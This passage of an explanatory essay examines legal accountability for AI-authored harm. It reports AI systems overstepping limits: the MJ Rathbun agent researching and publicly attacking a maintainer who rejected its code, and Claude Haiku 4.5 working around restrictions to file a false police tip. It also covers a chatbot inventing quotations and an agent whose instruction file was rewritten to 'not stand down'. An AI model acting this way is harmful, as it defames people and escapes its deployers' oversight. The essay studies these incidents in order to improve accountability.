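A second post on the blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes all this in the first person. It lists the commands that retrieved Shambaugh's record, under the note "Research the target", and includes a complaint that he had merged a 25% speed-up of his own while closing a 36% one. It attributes the rejection to "ego and insecurity" and gives "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

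Like Gemini's confession about Starbuck, this is a model's account of its own conduct, but it is somewhat better evidence because GitHub's public records show the submission, the comments and when they appeared. Those records can't confirm the motives given in the post, and the post doesn't mention anyone who might have asked for the attack.

The agent later published an apology, which, like Grok's remorseful note, did not commit anyone to anything. According to Willison, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about doing so.

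Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's article rather than to his own account or the full GitHub discussion. This is a rough estimate by the target of the attack, but it is plausible because people who read only the article saw a first-person complaint of discrimination and would have had to search GitHub for the other side.

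### How the deployer set the agent up

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer and online. A single developer, Peter Steinberger, built OpenClaw, and people install copies on their own machines (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*). Each copy has a personality file, SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of a session. The deployer and the agent can each edit this file. The standard version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and "This file is yours to evolve."

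The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the deployer's account. The deployer wanted to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software, and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own online accounts. It had instructions to check GitHub on a schedule, find projects, write code and submit it. The deployer rotated between models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

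The deployer supervised the agent mostly through short messages such as "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want." The deployer claims not to have asked for the article about Shambaugh or read it before it appeared. The deployer also says they replied "You should act more professional" when the agent reported that people were reacting badly.

In Kirk Ludwig's account of spokespeople, a principal may disown a remark that departs from what the spokesperson was told to say. This deployer probably could not use that excuse, since "Respond how you want" gave the agent almost no instructions to depart from.

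The agent's personality file had changed noticeably from the standard one. It now included the line "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, push back, and not let humans or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" the agent. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private material, and "everything else is fair game". The Decoder reports that Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked, because it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The file did not include an instruction to attack anyone, but an agent with those instructions could easily treat a rejected submission as the kind of bullying it was supposed to resist.

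Nobody seems to know who wrote some of these lines. In a passage quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the deployer could not say which model had added or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The deployer assumed that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, a model helped write the instructions that led to the article. The file also required the agent to inform its user of any change, so either the agent didn't do so or the deployer paid no attention. Either way, the deployer had let a program with a public blog rewrite its own instructions and had not kept track of the changes.

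### Who prompted the article

The best independent evidence comes from the agent's activity on GitHub. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours into that stretch.

No person could have done all of this by hand, but the article took only an hour or two of the 59, and somebody could have typed one instruction in that time. Shambaugh acknowledges this possibility in an interview with an actuaries' magazine (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*), though he thinks the deployer's claim to have been hands-off is more likely true than not. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such an article unprompted, but noted that telling one to do so would also be trivial.

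The deployer has an interest in saying that the agent acted alone. Some Hacker News commenters thought the agent's tone was close to the deployer's own, and suspected that the deployer gave it more direction than the deployer admits. The deployer also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh guesses that the deployer found the experiment too interesting to stop once the story had spread, which could be true whether or not the agent acted alone.

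The agent's own explanation doesn't clarify who is accountable. According to a comment from its account, quoted by Shambaugh, the instruction to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers came only after the incident. The comment also listed the agent's own account as its deployer, and Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight. The comment included the argument that a boss who calls for restraint only after the damage "bears less responsibility" than one who does so beforehand, though most people would think the opposite.

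The prompts and earlier versions of the personality file could probably have settled the question, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the deployer deleted the agent's virtual machine and server when shutting it down. The companies whose models it used may still hold some of the messages, but none would have the full set because of the rotation.

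Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether a person ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own. Either someone has a tool that makes harassment easy and untraceable, or software attacked a person who stood in its way, and both are bad. He is probably right about the danger to the next target, but the difference matters more for accountability. A deployer who ordered the attack chose its message, as Wyeth's marketers chose theirs, and meant to harm someone, while one who merely left the agent alone was careless. A commenter on his blog made the related objection that blurring the two lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as a malfunction.

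### Why none of the four parties was easy to reach

The deployer had the most control. The deployer alone decided that the agent would have a blog, publish without review, and approach projects whose maintainers had never asked for it. The deployer also made sure not to give the agent any of their own accounts. Several Hacker News commenters saw a double standard, because the deployer had guarded against harm to themselves while assuming that maintainers would, at worst, have to reject the code and block the account.

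Shambaugh would need the deployer's name to sue. He told Weiss that he would have to subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoena Google, and hope that the records identified a person. American courts do not order this kind of disclosure just because a plaintiff asks. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must first produce evidence strong enough to justify a trial. It refused to unmask someone who had attacked a town councilman online, because the posts were not the kind that readers would take as fact.

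That would be a problem for Shambaugh, who called the article defamatory in February but by March no longer thought it libellous. He told Weiss that the untrue parts were not seriously damaging. Some of the damaging parts were technically true, because he had rejected a contributor for being an AI agent, but that would be shameful only if the contributor were a person. His claim may therefore be too weak to get him the name, and without the name he cannot question the one person who knows how the article came about.

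The deployer apologised, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". Hacker News readers objected to the "if", since Shambaugh had already described the harm in public. The apology was better than the agent's in one respect, because it came from a party that could accept blame. But nobody can hold an anonymous person to a promise to do better, or check whether they start another agent.

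The models' developers are less directly involved. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked on their own websites, which suggests that developers can do something to prevent it. But nobody has established which model wrote this one. A different company's model may have added the line about not standing down, so even a complete record might leave two developers blaming each other. If a deployer runs an open model on a home computer, the model's developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

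OpenClaw's makers wrote the template that invites an agent to revise its own personality, and they could ship a more cautious one. But they cannot switch off somebody else's copy, and the deployer's file no longer matched the template. The makers are also getting harder to identify. Willison reports that 600 people had contributed to the program by mid-February, less than three months after its first lines of code were written. Free software licences usually disclaim liability, but they bind only people who use the program, and Shambaugh did not use it.

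GitHub hosted the submission, the comment and the blog. Its terms of service require an individual human to set up any automated account, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub could suspend the account or take down the article, but Section 230 would probably protect it from paying damages over the article, since GitHub, unlike Google in the Starbuck case, generated none of the text.

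Shambaugh didn't want the article removed, and he asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. He didn't know who was behind the account, and an email address does little to identify a person.

### The defence that California and Utah rule out

The deployer's account comes close to saying that the AI did it. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, six weeks before the article, bars that defense. When someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system over harm the system allegedly caused, the defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

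The law still lets a defendant dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault lies with someone else. If Shambaugh sued under Californian law, the deployer could not argue that the agent decided this by itself, but could argue that nobody would expect a personal attack from a coding agent with a rule against being an asshole. The two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, so a judge would have to decide where the barred one ends and the permitted one begins. Shambaugh could answer that the file also told the agent not to stand down, and that the deployer should have read it.

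AB 316 also does not stop the human parties from blaming each other. The deployer could point to the developer's training, and the developer could point to the personality file.

More importantly, AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim. A plaintiff still has to show that the defendant did something unlawful, which in a defamation suit includes showing fault. The law does not stop a defendant from contesting fault by saying they never saw the article.

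Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024, has a similar rule for the consumer-protection laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Under the Act, it is no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act", or helped someone to commit the violation. The first phrase fits a false first-person statement better than anything in the Californian law. A company whose chatbot misled customers about refunds could not blame the chatbot. But MJ Rathbun was not selling anything, so Utah's rule would not help Shambaugh.

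The Act also has a criminal provision, under which a person can be guilty of an offence if they intentionally prompt "or otherwise cause" generative AI to commit it. This plainly covers someone who orders an attack that is itself a crime. It less clearly covers someone who leaves an agent unattended, and criminal courts are usually reluctant to punish people for what they did not intend.

These laws may change little. The tribunal in Moffatt's case and the court in Hamm both refused to let a company blame its chatbot, and neither needed a special statute. AB 316 will spare plaintiffs from having to win that argument in every case, but it can't help anyone who has no defendant to sue.

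### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On February 13 the technology news site Ars Technica published a report on the attack. It attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. In one, which Shambaugh reprints, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become "part of a persistent public record".

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems from reading it. He guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations, and that the chatbot had made up plausible ones when it could not open the page. The quotations were not far from his real opinions, but they still weren't his, because readers take a quotation to mean that the person quoted chose those words and stands by them.

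Ars withdrew the report. On February 15 its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, admitted in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The site's senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, apologised and took responsibility, and Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars later dismissed him. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site's policy had already required clear labels on AI-generated material.

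Shambaugh considers this an example of the system working. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. Ars and the reporter had reputations to lose, while the agent had no reputation at stake and no named person behind it.

He is largely right, though it worked under good conditions. The invented quotations were attributed to Shambaugh, the one reader who could be certain they were false. He had a popular blog, and journalists were already following the story. Ars was vague at first about why it withdrew the article, and Shambaugh had to ask it to make clear that the rest of the story was sound. If a report had invented a quotation from someone less alert, the same editor might never have had reason to apply the same policy.

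### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

In a case from July 2026, the deployer was known to be Anthropic. During the company's own testing, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have misled no one.

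Anthropic described this and other incidents on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it had nobody else to blame. It had trained the model, designed the test and left the internet connection open. Unlike Shambaugh's attacker, it put its name to the incident, explained it and changed how it tests models. But it took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

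The police had good reason to complain. A detective who took the tip seriously in July could have spent weeks on it before anyone explained where it came from. The delay also shows the weakness of relying on a deployer to come forward, because a deployer can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic is a large company with staff who monitor its models, while MJ Rathbun had one person behind it, who occasionally asked whether there were any blog updates.

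Punishment for false reporting generally requires that somebody knew the report was false. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it. The company can be accountable for the tip even if no prosecutor could show that anyone lied.

### Tying an agent to a person

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identify themselves, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce them. A commenter on Hacker News expects a similar requirement that agents name the user they act for.

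Researchers had worked on versions of this idea before the attack. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system an identifier, as each aircraft has. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to ask after an accident or contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think the case is strongest for systems that can spend money or contact real people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry a credential showing which user had authorised it and for what.

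Either scheme would have helped Shambaugh if the deployer had joined it. If the agent's credential had only allowed it to submit code, and the blog's host had checked that credential, the agent might not have been able to publish the article. But a deployer who wants to harass someone will not register, and Shambaugh told Weiss that no central actor can impose guardrails on software that runs on a home computer. He therefore demands that platforms do the enforcing.

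A platform can turn away unregistered agents only if it can tell them from people. MJ Rathbun was easy to spot because its website described it as an agent and its writing did not sound human, but Shambaugh expects later agents to be less obvious. A platform that cannot tell the difference might ask all its users to prove they are human. Because of a few people's badly run agents, millions who have never run one would then have to hand over documents.

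The deployer has a privacy interest too, even after behaving carelessly. One Hacker News commenter wrote that "a hundred thousand angry strangers with pitchforks" are not the accountability anyone needs, and others expected death threats. Their opponents answered that the agent had started the naming and shaming, and that the deployer would surely have claimed credit if it had gone well. These are good reasons to think less of the deployer, but poor reasons to publish their home address.

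American law also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a woman had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax, and the Supreme Court struck down the law that required names on campaign leaflets. Someone who uses an agent to publish evidence against an employer could have as good a reason to stay anonymous as she did.

However, the person running an agent can be traceable without being publicly named. Drivers display a number plate, but strangers generally need a reason the authorities accept to get the name behind it. GitHub could similarly verify who runs an automated account, keep the name private, and release it when a court is satisfied that the complaint is serious. Shambaugh was willing to accept a similar arrangement, inviting the deployer to contact him anonymously and asking only for proof that they controlled the agent's accounts.

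This arrangement would still leave a store of names that hackers could steal or a government could demand. *Personhood Credentials* (Steven Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hold less information, using credentials that prove to a website that a real person is present without revealing which one. Such a credential might keep out agents with nobody behind them, but because it is designed to hide the person's identity, it would not have told Shambaugh whom to sue. Delaware's proposal to allow lawsuits against a company run by an AI agent would give an injured party a defendant without naming any individual, but only if someone had already set up a company for the agent.

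## Delaware's proposal to let a company run by an AI agent be sued

Shambaugh had nobody to sue, because the person behind MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous and an AI agent has no legal existence. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a partial remedy. A plan made public in June and July 2026 would let an AI agent manage a new kind of firm called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and anyone the AIC harmed could sue it in its own name. The agent still could not be a defendant, but a company with some money and an address would be answerable for its statements.

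Agents already run businesses on a small scale. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that decides on stock and prices at a shop in San Francisco, hires staff and posts monthly updates on its blog. If one of those posts falsely accused a supplier of fraud, the supplier would have to pursue the people behind the shop, whereas if the shop were an AIC, the supplier could sue the AIC, though perhaps not its owner.

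### How an AIC would work

The draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give each AIC a single owner, called its member. The member would provide the money and designate an AI agent as manager, and the agent would run the business without routine human supervision. An AIC could do anything lawful except banking, within the purpose stated in its founding document.

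AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which officials can exempt companies from some state rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice would choose the participants, and each test could last up to 24 months. Only companies and other legal entities organised in Delaware could apply, so MJ Rathbun's deployer would have had to form a company first.

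Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that the law can hold AI agents to account only if there are ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, establish who gave the agent authority and, where the risks are large, make sure there is money to pay. The draft deals with all of these to some extent. The founding document names the member, and a registered agent (a firm with a staffed office in Delaware, not software) accepts lawsuits. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test. But Delaware would exempt regulators' copies from its freedom of information law, so a reporter could not read them, and an injured party might have to sue before asking for them.

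An AIC's assets must also exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must have at least that amount in cash. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum.

Before dealing with a "counterparty", an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member's liability is limited, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity that does business with the AIC, which excludes individuals and anyone the AIC only writes about.

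If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was breaking the law or harming the state's residents, the Secretary could immediately suspend the participant and order its AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal to the committee but not to a court. Creditors and the Attorney General could separately ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. Applicants would have to swear that they are technically able to shut down their agent.

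The proposal is not law, and nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly when Quinn wrote on November 19, 2026. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that lawmakers are expected to take it up after they return in January. The bill needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state initiatives.

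### When the member has to pay

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC is "like any limited liability company", whose owners are not automatically liable for its debts. The member is liable, however, if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft defines "wilful" unusually broadly, to include someone who merely should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind.

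If the AIC was undercapitalised when it caused the harm, an injured party could also argue that it was only the member's instrument or had acted as the member's agent, and a court might then make the member pay. The member also remains responsible for its own conduct, such as ignoring complaints. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended, a doubt that seems reasonable given these exceptions.

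Zeberkiewicz's comparison leaves out employee liability, though. In an ordinary company, the owners are protected, but an employee who commits a wrong usually isn't. A manager who writes a defamatory post, for example, can be personally liable along with the company. An AIC's manager is software with no money, so the injured party has one fewer defendant.

### A loss larger than the AIC's capital

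Suppose the investors' website forms an AIC to write credit reports on small firms and sell them to lenders. The website puts in $250,000, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000. In one report, the agent repeats the false claim about the haulage firm's fine. A lender withdraws a loan, the firm loses several contracts, and a court awards it $900,000 against the AIC. The AIC has spent $50,000 on its defence and has $200,000 left.

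The draft leaves unclear who pays the rest. One clause protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", but another requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. The capital test counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit. A large enough claim could therefore make the AIC undercapitalised and require the website to put in more.

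| | Firm receives | Firm goes without | Website adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protection prevails | $200,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| The duty to add money prevails, and the website can pay | $900,000 | $0 | about $800,000 |
| The duty prevails, but the website has only $150,000 | $350,000 | $550,000 | $150,000 |

In the second case the website adds more than the missing $700,000 because the AIC must still have its minimum capital after paying the judgment.

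A court might well enforce the duty, since creditors' right to invoke it would otherwise be of little use. But then the website's protection would fail just when it was needed, and the drafters can hardly have wanted that. Zeberkiewicz described the protection as the incentive for joining the trial.

The haulage firm may also be unable to recover profits the AIC paid out earlier. If the AIC had paid the website $600,000 the previous year and still met the capital test afterwards, the website could keep the money. The firm could argue that $250,000 was never enough for a business that publishes claims about other companies' legal records, because the draft also requires "sufficient capital" for the AIC's line of business. Compulsory insurance would be a simpler solution. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it, and a $1 million policy covering false reports would have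 paid the firm in full in all three cases.

If the website had run the agent itself, the firm could have pursued the website for the full $900,000. On the first reading, the AIC gives the firm a clearly identified defendant but leaves it $700,000 short of what a court has decided it is owed.

### What an AIC is presumed to know

One clause would help people in Starbuck's position, who have to show what a company knew when a machine wrote the statement. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training, and that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. The presumption of knowledge is nearly the reverse of *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which correct information in the newspaper's files did not prove that the newspaper knew it.

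Delaware could not use this clause to lower the constitutional standard for public figures, because the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's presumption of malice in *Sullivan*. The clause might still help a private business such as the haulage firm. If the agent could have searched the regulator's register, the firm's lawyers would argue that the agent could "derive" that the firm had not been fined. The AIC would answer that being able to look up a fact is different from knowing it. The clause's wording doesn't settle which argument is right.

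### Whether a model can answer for its own statements

The AIC makes a company legally responsible for what a model writes. Philosophers have asked whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can control it. A machine that learns may follow rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator wrote or could have predicted. Blaming them would then be unfair, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

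This gap is narrower than it sounds for false statements. Anyone selling automated credit reports could predict that some would contain false accusations, even though nobody at the website could have predicted the sentence about the fine. The Hamm court reasoned similarly about questions to a clinic's chatbot about its doctors. A gap remains where a deployer took every sensible precaution. Even then, the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault, and an AIC would make this possible at least up to the limit of its capital.

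In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel argued that text-generating programs can compose original messages and imitate much of what speakers do. He proposed settling who is responsible through "proxy speech", in which law or convention assigns the words to a separate party. The AIC closely fits this description. On Nickel's approach, the agent's statements would commit the company, so the agent would not need to be able to commit itself to anything.

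Butlin and Viebahn set a stricter test. They require that an entity's outputs have the function of describing the world and that the entity can be sanctioned. They think some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but that fine-tuned models don't meet the second. Whether an agent could answer for its statements in this fuller sense depends on whether it understands them, can explain and correct them, can be sanctioned, and persists long enough to face the sanctions.

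A lack of understanding is probably no longer the main obstacle to saying that a model can make assertions. The model that found the 3SUM algorithm could presumably explain what a regulatory fine is and why accusing a haulage firm of incurring one would hurt it. Models are less reliable when they report their own evidence, and may write "I checked" when they ran no search. But careless people do this too, and nobody concludes that they can't make assertions.

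Models can also give reasons and correct errors, sometimes faster than a company's staff would, but they may invent the reasons. The signed log could show whether the agent had searched the register, whatever explanation it generated later. The draft defines signing as marking a record "with present intent to authenticate or adopt" it. The bill therefore presupposes that software can adopt words as its own, which is close to what the philosophers are arguing about.

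The haulage firm could sue an AIC, which could then lose its money. This partly meets Butlin and Viebahn's requirement for sanctions, but a fine on the company is a sanction on the agent only if it makes some difference to the agent. The law review article *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that coherent, goal-directed AI entities will respond rationally to incentives such as liability. That seems plausible for an agent instructed to protect its company's capital. A lawsuit would interfere with that goal, so the agent might check the register more often. Liability would then be a useful deterrent even if the agent had no feelings about the loss, though some philosophers would say that this steers the agent's behaviour without holding it responsible.

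Continuity is harder to establish. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, while some of them consult models from other companies. If one copy promised a repair by Tuesday, it is unclear which of them would have to keep the promise. The Delaware draft lets a member retrain or replace the agent, so a different model might be in charge by the time a complaint arrived. The AIC would still be the same company, as a bank is after its manager retires, and would still be bound by its promises. This may be the best argument for using a company, but the tests end within two years and a false report can stay online for longer.

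### Legal personhood as a practical tool

Supporters of the AIC don't need to claim that a model can meet these conditions. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban on companies run by agents would fail. In their view, without a lawful home in the United States, the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court could reach, whereas a legal identity would provide a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. Others who favour limited legal personhood for AI also treat it as a governance tool that does not depend on whether a model is conscious. One such design would place the AI's company inside a holding company controlled by humans.

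Both writers stand to gain if companies use the scheme, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits participants. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* says their account "is not neutral reporting". The state would also collect $1,000 a year from each AIC, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said this would benefit its revenues. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

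The point about anonymous systems is weak because, as with voluntary agent IDs, a deployer who wants to stay hidden will not apply. The companies that do apply will already be on Delaware's register, where an injured party could find them without an AIC.

Nay has a better argument, which draws on an essay he co-wrote in *Science* in 2023. He argued there that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an agent from running an ordinary company. If that is right, a deployer could already put an agent in charge of a subsidiary that has almost no money and no duty to keep a log. An AIC would be better than that for the haulage firm, but the state could require capital and logs without offering new protection in return.

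Critics mostly object to the protection. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by WHYY, worries about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley called the protection too generous, according to TechSpot. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to remove liability. The draft's clauses conflict, which suggests that the state has not yet settled the question.

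Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. These laws may not conflict with Delaware's plan, because the legal person in an AIC is the company, not the agent. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, conflicts more directly because it would bar AI systems from managing companies and make the systems' owners or users responsible for the harm the systems cause. Under such a rule, the haulage firm could presumably pursue the website for the full $900,000.

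## What disclosure rules require and what disclosure does to readers

Delaware's draft bill would require a company run by an AI agent to tell its business partners, but not its readers, who owns it and where to complain. Laws written for readers mostly require a label disclosing that a machine produced the text. The main rule in the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2026. It lets a publisher leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes responsibility for it.

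### Notices for chatbots and labels for published text

Article 50 divides its duties between deployers and "providers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A chatbot's developer is usually its provider, but the investors' website could also be a provider if it hired a contractor to build its chatbot and ran it under the website's name.

The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that providers must give this notice from the start of the first interaction. With such a notice on Air Canada's chatbot, Jake Moffatt would have known that software was answering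 him, but not whether the airline would honour the answer. Providers must also mark their systems' output in a form that other software can detect but readers will not see.

Deployers must label text they use AI to generate or alter if it is published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission (2026) explains this phrase in guidelines dated July 20. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, health, consumer safety and any economic or financial development that people might debate. The guidelines include investor information on a listed company's website among their examples, so the haulage post would probably need a label. A chatbot's news summary does not count as published if only the person who asked for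 it can see it. If the model had made the same accusation in a private chat, the reader would have been entitled only to a notice that it was a chatbot.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A European who ran an agent like MJ Rathbun as a hobby would probably not have to label an article like the one about Scott Shambaugh. A label would not have helped Shambaugh, since he already knew an AI agent had written the article.

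### A label or a responsible publisher

A deployer may omit the label from a text if a human has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The guidelines set a fairly high standard for the first condition. A reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. An editor must be able to approve, change or reject the text based on its content. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not qualify. The exemption no longer applies if a model makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The second condition requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

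The exemption makes sense if readers need someone to answer for a text more than they need to know how it was produced. It ensures that the text has such a person, whom Goffman calls the principal, while a label does not. An editor who has checked the accusation against the haulage firm can produce the evidence for it or correct it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to read what their models write. Since models now help with so much ordinary translation and editing, readers would soon learn very little from a label on all of it.

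For many publishers, however, the responsibility adds no new burden. The German courts held Aesthetify and Google answerable for text that nobody at either company had written or read, so a publisher can hardly avoid that responsibility by declining the exemption. To qualify for the exemption, it only has to add the review.

A more serious weakness is that Article 50 requires a label or a responsible party, but never both. A website could publish thousands of unreviewed accusations and comply with Article 50 by labelling each one as machine-written, without telling readers whom to contact. Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) questioned in *AI-generated journalism* whether the Act would give news readers the transparency they hope for.

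Even when the exemption applies, the responsible party may be hard to find. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Who has to say it was AI?* (2026) observes that the law does not appear to require an outlet to name its responsible editor. Article 50 says only that somebody must hold the responsibility. The Commission's guidelines add that this party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, but they allow a publisher to put these in its website's terms and conditions. The guidelines are stricter about AI labels, which they do not accept in the terms of use because people often do not read them.

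### When the review is nominal

If an editor approves a text without really reading it, readers get neither the label nor the check that was supposed to replace it. They are in much the same position as the doctors who read Wyeth's articles and assumed that the academics named on them had weighed the evidence.

Publishers will be tempted to cut the review short, since models save them money by producing text faster than people can read it. An editor who approves 120 items in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including fact-checking. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explain how they are changing their workflows as human oversight comes under growing pressure. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets, some in Croatia and Italy, that use agents to report, edit and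 publish. In the EU, such an outlet must label its articles on public matters unless a person examines each one properly.

How much examination is enough remains uncertain. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a researcher interviewed in Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), thinks regular professional editing will qualify, but that each person's responsibilities must be clear. Small outlets may have to write down their editorial policies for the first time.

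A publisher that only pretends to review is also difficult to catch. An article without a label may have been written by a person, fall outside the rule, or have been thoroughly reviewed, and as the Media and Journalism Research Center points out, nobody can tell which from outside. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, which would then need the publisher's records of who read the text and what they changed. A false statement might be a useful starting point. If the regulator's register shows no fine, that casts doubt on an editor's claim to have checked the haulage post, although careful editors also miss things.

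The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a website with an annual turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

### The dates now in force and the code of practice

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, shortly before Article 50 took effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the August 2 start date for the chatbot notice and the text label. Of the Article 50 duties, it delayed only machine-readable marking, and only for systems already on the market by August 2, whose providers had until December 2, 2026. Publishers do not have to label anything they published before August 2, but they must label AI-generated text that was generated before that date and published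 later, unless it qualifies for the exemption.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and the Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, summarises what signatories promise. Deployers agree to use labels or icons that people will notice at once, and to have policies for human review and editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate, so signatories can show that they comply with the law by following it. A deployer that does not sign has to justify its own methods and can expect more questions from regulators.

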